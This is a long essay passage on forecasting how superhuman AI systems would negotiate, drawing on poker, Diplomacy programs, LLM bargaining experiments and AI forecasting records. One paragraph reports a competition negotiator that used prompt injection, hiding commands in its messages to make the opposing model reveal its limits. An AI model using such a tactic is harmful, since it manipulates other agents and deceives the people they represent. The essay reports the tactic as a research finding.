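The guarantee no longer holds with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly. If each player works out an equilibrium alone and takes a place in it, two of them may therefore end up side by side.

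Brown and Sandholm designed Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit poker, to beat people rather than to find an equilibrium. They trained it by self-play in eight days, using computing power that would have cost about $144 to rent. It then played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals and won 48 big blinds per 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 25. When single professionals played against five copies of it, the copies won 32 big blinds per 1,000 hands on average.

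Theory did not guarantee a result this good. A likely reason for it is that poker players rarely need to coordinate their moves. The rules forbid them to team up, and a player can usually do well by making good bets without help from the others.

The programs' play agreed with some expert advice and contradicted the rest:

| Advice or common practice | What the programs did |
|---|---|
| The dealer has an advantage in heads-up limit poker | Cepheus confirmed it |
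| Don't "limp", or enter a hand by calling instead of raising | Cepheus limps 0.06% of the time as the dealer. Pluribus tried limping in training and dropped it, except for the player who has already put in half the bet |
| As the dealer, make the last allowed raise in the first round with many different hands | Cepheus almost never does this, even with a pair of aces |
| Don't "donk bet", or end one round with a call and open the next with a bet | Pluribus does this far more often than professionals |

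When Carnegie Mellon University announced Pluribus, it explained that most players avoid donk betting because they see it as a weak move that usually makes no strategic sense. The experts were right on two of these four points, but we can't treat that as a success rate, since researchers choose to report the cases that seem most interesting. The examples do show that long experience of human play is an unreliable guide to particular moves in superhuman play.

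### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players on a map of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. On each turn, players write orders for their units, then all reveal them at the same time. There are no dice. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help, so players have to form alliances.

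All units are equally strong, so a unit can push another out of a province only with *support* from a second unit. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a unit next to a province that a third player is defending. If one attacks and the other supports, the attacker takes the province. If both attack, they block each other, and if both give support, nothing happens. Both want to cooperate, but each would rather be the attacker, as in the Battle of the Sexes.

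In "no-press" Diplomacy, players can't send messages, so they have to guess each other's orders from past moves and shared habits. Early programs learned these habits from human games. DipNet was trained on more than 150,000 of them, as described in *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019). A later program, SearchBot, also learned from human games but compared possible orders before choosing. It ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular website, according to a forum post titled *Human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*.

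Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, then tried to train a Diplomacy program without human data. Self-play alone had been enough for chess and poker, even six-player poker. Their program, DORA, started with no knowledge of strategy. On each turn, it generated plausible orders for every player, calculated an approximate equilibrium among them, and learned from the result. It found new orders by taking good ones and changing what a few neighbouring units did.

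DORA's first test was a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and most of its games as France, the harder side. Its average score, after a statistical correction to reduce noise, was 78%. The record of self-play in other zero-sum games would lead us to expect this result.

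DORA still wasn't close to an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program to beat it, and that program won about 90% of the time.

### Strong players who don't fit together

In the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues had one program play against six copies of another. If the programs were equally good and compatible with each other, the lone player would score one-seventh, or 14.3%. The researchers also tested a fourth program, listed in the table as "Human start". They trained it on human games and then improved it by self-play, while still drawing its possible orders from a model of human players.

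| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human start | 0.5% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human start | 2.2% |
| DORA, run 1 | DORA, run 2 | 7.5% |
| DORA, run 2 | DORA, run 1 | 3.2% |

A ranking by strength cannot explain these scores. DORA got less than an equal share among SearchBots, which suggests that DORA was weaker, but SearchBot got almost nothing among DORAs, which suggests that SearchBot was weaker. Each program did well among players that behaved as it had been trained to expect, and badly among others.

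The last two rows matter most for our question. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA twice by the same method, changing only the random seed. The two runs should have been about equally skilled, and neither had learned human habits that could interfere. Yet each did poorly when all the other players were copies of the other run. Skill at the game hadn't prepared either run for the way an equally skilled stranger would play.

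Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the two runs settled on different equilibria. In the example with Alice and Bob, one run might have learned that the northern unit attacks and the southern one supports, and the other the reverse. Either habit works perfectly when everyone shares it. But the method isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with seven players, so the runs may simply have learned different habits that worked well enough against copies of themselves.

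Either way, this is direct evidence that skill doesn't determine which equilibrium players reach. It also supports Torges's claim that AI systems from separate projects are more likely to fail at bargaining. If two runs of the same code can't work together, we shouldn't assume that the products of two rival companies will.

DORA's failure doesn't show that minds much smarter than DORA would fail in the same way, because DORA had an unusual handicap. It couldn't send messages, and its training had never rewarded it for learning a stranger's habits during a game. A more capable player might notice after a few turns that its neighbours always attack from the north, and start supporting those attacks.

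Adapting works best when only one side does it. If Alice and Bob each adapt to what the other did last turn, they might both attack, then both give support, and keep failing to coordinate. They could break this pattern by choosing at random until one attacks and the other supports. They are less likely to do so when each wants to be the one who takes the province, because each then has a reason to wait for the other to give in.

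### Keeping a program close to human play

The human-start program scored 36.3% among SearchBots, more than three times DORA's score. It also learned by self-play, but starting from human play led it to a style that suited human-like partners.

A more systematic method gives the program a penalty for straying from what people do. In its simplest form, the program plays order a with a probability proportional to

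h(a) × exp(v(a)/λ),

where h(a) is how often people would play that order in the same position, v(a) is how good the program thinks it is, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would play order A 90% of the time and order B 10%. If the program rates the two orders equally, it copies the human percentages. If it thinks B is better by 0.1, and λ is 0.1, it plays B 23% of the time. If λ is only 0.01, it plays B almost always.

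The penalty therefore has the most influence when the program rates different orders as about equally good. For example, which of two allies attacks may matter very little to their joint success, as long as both expect the same thing. In such cases, the formula selects orders based on human habits, which DORA had no information about.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that programs with such a penalty were much stronger than programs that only imitated people, and that they predicted human moves at least as well. Searching for good moves evidently doesn't have to make a program worse at predicting people.

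Meta (2022) used the same general approach in Cicero, a program for the full game, in which players negotiate by message. Cicero used the other players' messages and moves to estimate their intentions, planned its own moves, and then wrote messages to fit the plan. *Human level full press diplomacy* quotes Meta's description of the part that wrote the messages, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text and then on more than 40,000 human games. The planning part gave the language model the moves that a message should support, and filters removed messages that contained mistakes.

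*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. This was the first human-level performance in the full game of Diplomacy. It is good evidence that a program can negotiate successfully with people when it has learned their language and conventions.

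Cicero is weaker evidence about how superhuman minds would negotiate with each other, because it wasn't superhuman and didn't have to work out conventions with a stranger. To see whether conversation solves DORA's problem, researchers would have to train two negotiators separately, without human games, and then let them talk. The negotiators would also need a common language, and a language learned from people would bring human conventions with it.

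Of the four targets of prediction, these experiments most support predicting how results change with conditions. We can predict with some confidence that a program will do better among people if it learns from people, and that two programs will cooperate better if they share a history. But nobody could have predicted which habits each run of DORA would develop, and there was little basis for predicting that one run would score 7.5% among copies of the other rather than 14% or 1%.

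### Fixed rules, given goals and bounded stakes

In all of these games, the players have to accept the rules. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ legal sets of orders on a turn, but DORA had no way to sign a binding treaty or let its neighbours read its code. Real negotiators can often change the rules. A very capable Alice and Bob might avoid DORA's problem by agreeing on a procedure before they start, or make it worse by racing to commit first.

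The games also specify what each player wants. When a game of Diplomacy ended in a draw, Bakhtin and colleagues gave each surviving player a score of

c² / (the sum of c² for all survivors),

where c is the number of supply centres that the player held. If three survivors hold 12, 11 and 11 centres, the leader scores 144/386, or 37.3%. If survivors simply shared the victory equally, the leader would score 33.3%, and nobody would have a reason to fight over the extra centre. So even a small change in the players' goals can change how hard they should bargain. In Diplomacy, anyone can look up the scoring rule, but nobody can do this for an AI whose goals came out of a training process that its developers only partly understand.

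Finally, the stakes in Diplomacy are limited. Scores always add up to 100%, so when Alice and Bob fail to coordinate, the points they lose go to the other players. No outcome can leave everyone worse off, as a war could. A program can also lose as often as it needs to while learning. DORA's failed attacks and broken alliances in training used up only computing time, while two superintelligences deciding whether to fight over the same resources might have only one chance to get it right.

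## Experiments with AI systems that negotiate

DORA could only play Diplomacy and could not use language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can negotiate over almost anything in ordinary English, and researchers have begun to have them negotiate with each other. The models come in many sizes and generations, so we can compare dozens of negotiators of differing ability. If the way they bargained changed steadily with ability, we would have some basis, though a shaky one, for guessing how models far stronger than these would bargain.

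### Reaching a deal

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer can resell it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), while the seller considers both equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and if they never agree, both get nothing.

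The models received the payoff formulas but no advice on strategy. A profitable deal always existed, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply. In the equilibrium that Liang and Xu used as a benchmark, ideal negotiators secure nearly all the surplus in an average of 1.25 rounds.

The study covered 9,840 negotiations, including 2,160 in which a model faced a copy of itself. The copies agreed 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the possible surplus, but they took 2.98 rounds on average. Liang and Xu sorted each company's models into three tiers, from its flagship down to an older baseline model:

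| Tier | Agreement | Share of possible surplus | Rounds | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

More capable models wasted less, but they also took longer. The prompts gave both sides discount factors, and once Liang and Xu included the penalty for delay, the flagship models lost their advantage, securing 65.3% of the surplus to the baseline models' 65.4%. The penalty is artificial, because a round takes a language model only seconds, and Liang and Xu treat it as a stress test. Still, the prediction that smarter negotiators waste less holds in this experiment only if delay reduces the value of a deal only slightly.

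In a loss-making deal, at least one side agrees to terms on which it should expect to lose money, which the prompts told the models not to do. One of the safest predictions from bargaining theory was that nobody knowingly accepts less than their fallback is worth, and here the fallback was zero. The baseline models' behaviour fits that prediction only if they did not know they were accepting a loss. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. It may have miscalculated, failed to check, or ignored the instruction.

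Nearly all of these deals involved two older models that don't reason at length before answering. GPT-4o-mini made a loss-making deal 36% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 20% of the time. The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasons first, and its rate was 2.9%. The improvement looks more like a threshold than a steady trend, and we can't tell whether reasoning or being newer made the difference.

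Capability accounted for less than 5% of the variation in surplus among the deals that made money for both sides. In Liang and Xu's analysis, it accounts for 66% of the variation that their experimental conditions explain, but those conditions explain only about 7% of the total. The flagship models were also already so close to 100% that this task couldn't show whether a superhuman negotiator would be any better.

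### Who gets the larger share

The same experiment gives a less tidy picture of how the models divided the surplus. These are the buyer's average shares when each model faced a copy of itself:

| Company | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Alibaba | 91% | 67% | 53% |

In every tier, the buyer did best with Alibaba's model and worst with OpenAI's. The buyer's share rose with capability for Google's and Alibaba's models but not for OpenAI's. The company that made a model is therefore a better predictor of the split than the model's capability. Three companies are a small sample, though, and Liang and Xu could not identify what in the companies' training methods caused the differences.

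A model's results against itself can also be misleading. When Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, negotiated with itself, the buyer got 91% of the surplus, which could mean that the model is an excellent buyer or a terrible seller. To find out which, Liang and Xu paired the flagships of three companies with one another. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, the lowest share of the three. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which split the surplus almost evenly with itself, did best against the others, with 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

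All 1,440 of these negotiations between different companies' models ended in agreement. This is some evidence against Torges's claim that bargaining is more likely to fail between independently developed systems, and it contrasts with DORA's failures against a separately trained copy. But the language models had been trained on much the same human writing, and they could keep making offers until both accepted one.

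Among models from a single company, the more capable one did get more of the surplus. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35% of the surplus. When GPT-5.2 bought from GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 52%. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out longer before agreeing.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend and could not intervene once trading started. The employees carried out the trades from only one market, in which Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, represented everyone. The models made 186 deals in that market, worth just over $4,000 in total. In two parallel markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

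For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each difference is 12–13% of a typical sale. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Some of the price advantage may come from Opus finding better trading partners rather than bargaining harder.

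The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models and rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The clearest trend with model size comes from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which six versions of the model Qwen2.5 haggled with each other over the prices of real products. The versions ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Larger versions got better prices both as buyers and as sellers.

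"Better" was harder to define when Zhu and colleagues compared nine models from different families. GPT-4o-mini earned the most per sale but closed few sales, while GPT-3.5 closed many sales at thin margins. GPT-4.1 balanced the two and made over 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. In negotiations with GPT-3.5, the choice of seller affected the average discount more than the choice of buyer did. Changing the seller shifted it by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer shifted it by at most 2.6.

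### A test of the theory of patience

Liang and Xu told both sides how patient each was, so their results also test Rubinstein's prediction that the more patient party gets more. The benchmark gives the buyer 13% of the surplus when the seller is patient and the buyer is impatient, and 91% when those roles are reversed. When the models faced copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% and 71%, respectively.

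The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change but greatly overestimated its size. In these two cases, predicting an equal split would have been more accurate overall, with errors of 10 and 21 percentage points, compared with 27 and 21 for the benchmark. Where the theory predicted extreme splits, all nine models reached more even ones.

The theory also predicted bluffs with mixed success. A buyer with high demand may want to pretend that demand is low to keep the seller from charging more. On average, buyers with high demand did this 14% of the time, while buyers with low demand pretended to have high demand 1% of the time, which they had no reason to do. But buyers with high demand bluffed least when they were impatient, the opposite of what the equilibrium implies.

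### A small model trained to bargain

In most of these comparisons, the more capable model is also larger or newer and better at many other things. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separated bargaining skill from general capability. They trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model with 30 billion parameters, as a buyer by rewarding it for good deals.

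The buyer had a secret budget B, and the seller had a secret cost C. If they agreed on a price P, the buyer's reward was

(B − P) / |B − C|.

The reward was the buyer's share of the surplus. If the budget is $50, the cost is $30 and the price is $35, the buyer gets $15 of the $20 surplus, for a reward of 0.75. Failing to agree earned 0, and offering more than the budget earned −1.

The model first learned to open with very low offers. Sellers then often refused to deal, so it became more moderate. Later, it went back to low opening offers but combined them with more persuasive arguments, and it reached agreement about 90% of the time. With a budget of $56 for one product, the untrained model opened at $50 and then offered the full $56. The trained model opened at $10 and bought the product for $30.

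Liu and colleagues then compared it with other models as buyers of 128 products that it had not seen in training:

| Buyer | Parameters | Average reward | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained to bargain | 30 billion | 0.77 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | unknown | 0.40 | 92% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 0.34 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 671 billion | 0.32 | 92% |
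| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 0.11 | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 30 billion | 0.01 | 73% |

A model trained to bargain earned nearly twice as much as GPT-5.4 and more than twice as much as a model over thirty times its size. Without that training, it earned almost nothing. This is the best evidence so far that general capability poorly predicts how much a negotiator will get.

The result shows that a capable model doesn't automatically bargain hard, so anyone forecasting how a future AI will negotiate needs to consider what its developers trained it to do. General capability could still help. GPT-5.4 had no comparable training in this study, and it may have been too accommodating rather than incapable of bargaining hard. With the same training, it might well beat the smaller model.

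The trained model also did well against a seller it had never faced. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained model earned an average reward of 0.41 as the buyer, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. But it closed fewer deals, 75% compared with GPT-5.4's 91%.

Suppose each negotiation offered one unit of surplus. The trained buyer would get about 0.41 units and the seller 0.34, with 0.25 lost to failed deals. If GPT-5.4 were the buyer, it would get 0.18 and the seller 0.73, with 0.09 lost. The trained model is therefore better than GPT-5.4 at taking a larger share, but worse at finding deals that benefit both sides.

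Liu and colleagues trained only the buyer, so we don't know what would happen if both sides had this training. They might get stuck, as the buyer did early in training, or they might learn when to give way.

### Specialised programs in a crowded market

Programs that aren't language models can also beat them at bargaining. de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers haggle over prices. Each negotiates with several possible partners at once, and a matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers based on the agreed prices.

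The researchers tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters as both shippers and carriers in this market. They compared each model with three specialised programs on its own side. One program calculates which offer has the best expected result, and another learned by imitation. The language models did significantly worse than these two programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none.

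The third program follows simple rules for when to concede. The language models did worse than this program in 10 of 18 comparisons and better in 4, with no clear difference in the rest. Two of the four wins are doubtful because the models often failed to find a partner and so scored zero, while the rule-based program was losing money.

None of the nine was a leading model, so stronger ones might do better. Size didn't reliably predict performance among the nine. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had the highest average profit of all the shippers, though its lead over the specialised programs could have been due to chance. A DeepSeek model of the same size found a partner only 2.5% of the time, mainly because it ran too slowly on the researchers' computer to meet the 90-second limit.

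The tournament also shows how specialised training can fail in a new setting. One of the non-language programs learned to bargain in isolated negotiations, where it had no rivals. As a carrier in a balanced market, it found a partner 62% of the time. When shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, that rate fell to 16%. Liu and colleagues' buyer also trained with one seller at a time, so it might have similar trouble if other buyers could outbid it.

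### The same model with different instructions

How a model bargains also depends on what people tell it to do. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The negotiators faced each other in about 120,000 negotiations, including ones over a job offer, a tenancy and the sale of a chair. All of them ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in model capability can't explain the results.

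Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm negotiators, who were friendly and attentive to the other side's needs, reached more deals but got less out of the deals they reached. Dominant negotiators got more out of their deals but created less value for the two sides together. Research on human negotiators has found similar patterns.

The negotiator that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, hiding commands in its messages to make the other model reveal its bargaining position. This tactic has no close human equivalent. If the other model then offered less than the limit it had revealed, the negotiator asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

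Someone who had studied only bargaining theory would probably have missed this tactic. Fearon's model assumes that one side can keep its secrets. A superhuman negotiator may have better ways to extract secrets or protect them, and we can't use what each side knows at the start to predict which side would succeed.

The overall winner was less devious. Its instructions were to prepare a detailed analysis before negotiating and keep it from the other side. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked near the top for creating value, claiming value and leaving the other side satisfied.

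Instructions don't always have much effect. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that people who asked their models to bargain aggressively didn't get significantly better prices, once it accounted for the higher prices those sellers had wanted to begin with. But in Liang and Xu's experiment, changing the stated discount factors shifted the division more than changing any other condition. Changing a number in the payoff formula may matter more than asking a model to be tough. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) add in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that the effects of a personality could differ between underlying models.

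### Are more capable models more coherent?

Coherence arguments suggest that capable agents will behave more consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a related idea by asking whether a model's mistakes are systematic or random. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

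Suppose the right demand in a negotiation is 50 units. One model always demands 60, while another demands 40 or 60 with equal probability. The average squared error is 100 for both models, but it is all bias for the first and all variance for the second. We could easily predict the first model's next demand from its record, but we would guess the second's correctly only half the time.

Hägele and colleagues gave several models exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, and sampled at least 30 answers to most of them. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its error that was random. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models had a smaller share of random error on easy questions and tended to have a larger share on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

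Higher error-incoherence doesn't necessarily make a model harder to predict. Suppose a small model's error is 100, of which 50 is variance, and a larger model's error is 20, of which 15 is variance. The larger model has higher error-incoherence (75% rather than 50%), but its answers vary less. The measure also requires a right answer for comparison, which the demand game doesn't have.

This also isn't the kind of incoherence that lets someone drain Alice's resources by trading with her in circles, since a model could have perfectly consistent preferences and still make random mistakes in acting on them. Evidence on the preferences themselves is also mixed. *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?* (2024) found that small models tended to choose strategies based on superficial features, while larger ones gave more weight to the value of the outcomes. But most of the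 larger models were unreliable when the researchers varied the problem.

### What people expect of AI players

If people could predict how today's models play strategic games, we might trust their intuitions about stronger models a little more. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) gives some evidence on this from a 2024 experiment with 72 students.

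The students played a game in which three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Nobody has a good reason to pick above 67, since the target can't be higher than that. If everyone works this out, nobody should pick above 44 either, and the same reasoning repeats down to zero, the equilibrium.

Students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose zero against the models said they expected them to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. But both models picked 50, so the students had expected far too much strategic reasoning from them. They would also have been wrong to assume that the models would play like other students.

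This mistake didn't hurt the students, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. In the demand game, a similar mistake could leave both players with nothing. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which are very old models, and Barak and Costa-Gomes inferred the students' expectations from their choices and explanations instead of asking for forecasts. It is therefore weak evidence of how well people would predict current models, but it does show that people can expect an AI to be more rational than it is.

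### Human habits, small stakes and missing commitments

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of advice about meeting in the middle. This may be why they pulled Liang and Xu's divisions towards an even split, and why models from rival companies always reached agreement. If so, these habits might last only until developers have a strong reason to remove them. In only 60 rounds of training, Liu and colleagues turned a buyer that opened close to its limit into one that opened far below it. A superhuman AI that had learned mainly from the results of its own actions might bargain even less like a person.

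The stakes were also low. In Project Deal, half the items sold for $12 or less. If Liang and Xu's models failed to agree, both got nothing, and neither could seize the other's goods or start a fight. We can learn something about haggling from these experiments, but they don't test Fearon's explanations for war.

Finally, the models had no good way to bind themselves. People can write a limit into a model's instructions, but GPT-4o-mini often broke a direct instruction not to accept a loss. More capable models almost always obeyed it, which makes such a limit more useful to the person who sets it. But the other side still can't verify the limit, so it is not a credible commitment. The negotiators in these experiments also couldn't read each other's programs or lock in a demand that the other could check. We therefore can't infer from a near-perfect rate of agreement whether the same models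 would race to commit if they had those tools.

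## Methods for reasoning under deep uncertainty

Nobody has a tested model of how superhuman minds would bargain, and informed people disagree widely about the chances of each outcome. This is *deep uncertainty*, a state in which people neither know nor agree on the right model or the probabilities. Developers and governments still have to make decisions in that state, and several methods exist for doing so. The track record of AI forecasts shows why they might need these methods.

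### The record of AI forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that the predicted dates were often fifty years apart. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which suggested that expertise didn't help.

The second finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala's public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently misread a column recording how each person reached their prediction, so Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, and when Armstrong sorted the predictions again, the groups differed. Researchers on general AI put it 10–25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared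 with 27% for other AI researchers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the original claim.

The 2012 paper also draws on research on expertise, which finds that people judge well when they face the same task repeatedly, get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) contrasts weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained, with intelligence analysts, who may never find out whether they were right. Someone predicting how superhuman minds will bargain is in a worse position than the analyst, because no such bargaining has ever happened.

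More recent forecasts are easier to score. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But the experts were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. It cost $7.50.

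Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. People who did well on these questions and people who did badly didn't differ consistently in their views about long-run risks, so their scores are little help in deciding whom to trust about the distant future.

The institute's newer panel has had similar trouble. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers.

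*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026, the experts surveyed predicted AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in an earlier survey was about right on benchmark scores for 2025 but too low on revenue. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

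All of these forecasts concern dates, test scores, prices and the like, not whether two AIs will reach a deal or how they will divide the gains. The closest study is a later one by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who examined five famous AI predictions, including Omohundro's about the drives most AIs would share. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgment. Five cases can't show how well models would do on bargaining, but they are a reason to state assumptions openly.

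### Claims that hold in many models

One cautious approach is to keep only claims that hold in many different models. The biologist Richard Levins, who recommended this for ecology, wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model is wrong somewhere, but if models with different faults give the same result, that result probably doesn't come from any one fault.

Checking a claim against several models works only if the models are independent. In the standard bargaining models, for example, Bob never loses by having a better fallback. This claim seems robust because all those models leave out the possibility that Alice binds herself in advance to punish him for it. Suppose Bob would normally get 50 units, but Alice has installed a program that refuses to deal with him if he builds a fallback. If he builds one worth 30, he ends up with 30 instead of 50.

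Claims that hold in nearly every model tend to be weak. We can be confident that Bob won't knowingly accept less than his fallback is worth, but that leaves open most of what a developer would like to know.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest a related test for trends and historical comparisons: imagine that history had gone slightly differently, and ask whether the pattern would still have appeared. They think Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in computing power, does well on this test because it seems to require little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. Bakhtin and colleagues in effect ran the test when they trained DORA twice, and a forecast of the second agent's behavior based on the first's would have failed.

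### Explanations in place of slogans

DiGiovanni argued in 2026 that common predictions such as "a superhuman AI will not let itself be exploited" are only heuristics, and that we should replace them with *mechanistic explanations*. To explain what Bob will do in a negotiation with Alice, we list his options, ask how he would expect Alice to respond to each and why, and then work out which option looks best to him.

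Whether Bob should accept a safe Pareto improvement from Alice depends on what he expects to gain and lose by accepting. Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance that their demands will clash, and that accepting would save him 20 units if they did. Accepting then gains him 8 units on average, so he should refuse only if he expects to lose more than that in other ways, for instance because Alice would raise her demand. She has no such incentive if the improvement applies only when she makes the demand she would have made anyway. In that case, it would be wrong to predict that Bob will ignore the offer on the grounds that responding means "moving second" and so invites exploitation.

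We can also use the method to identify what we would need to know. Alice can study Bob's past deals, but he may have made them when less was at stake, and he has probably changed his mind about other negotiators since. Even with a complete record of his behaviour, she might not be able to predict what he will do now.

A mechanism shows how something could happen, without showing how often it will. We can explain almost any behaviour if we can choose the beliefs behind it, so the explanation is only as good as the reasons for expecting those beliefs. DiGiovanni accepts that heuristics can capture things our models leave out. An AI that learned from human writing might also follow the slogan itself, and refuse an insulting offer even when accepting would serve it better.

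### Reasoning from training

A decade or more ago, people who wanted to say anything definite about superintelligences had little choice but to assume ideal agents. We can now reasonably guess that developers might build the first ones by extending today's methods, so we can ask what behaviour the training rewards, which systems companies will choose to deploy, and which of those will do well enough for others to copy.

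Liu and colleagues trained an AI buyer that earned nothing from failed talks but was not penalized for them. It bargained harder than GPT-5.4 but closed fewer deals.

If each failed negotiation had also reduced the reward by k, the trained buyer's average reward against a GPT-5.4 seller would have been 0.41 − 0.25k, compared with 0.18 − 0.09k for GPT-5.4's softer style. The softer style does better when k is above about 1.4. So we might expect an AI trained with large penalties for failed talks to bargain more gently than an equally intelligent one trained with small penalties. Researchers can test this prediction on existing models, unlike a claim about ideal agents.

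DORA's two runs showed that training doesn't determine everything. Outsiders may not know the details of how a company trains its AI, and future methods could be very different. A capable AI might also think about how it bargains and decide to change its approach. Its training would affect how it judged the alternatives, but we have little experience of how far such reflection would take it from its original habits.

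### Working out what is possible

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed *exploratory engineering* to study technologies that nobody can build yet. The method is to work out from known science what such a technology could do, with generous margins for error. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used this kind of reasoning to argue that rockets could reach space, without needing to know who would build them or when.

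The proof that two FairBots cooperate gives a similar result for bargaining. It shows that agents able to read each other's programs could cooperate without already trusting each other. More advanced agents might find better designs, but FairBot's design would still be possible.

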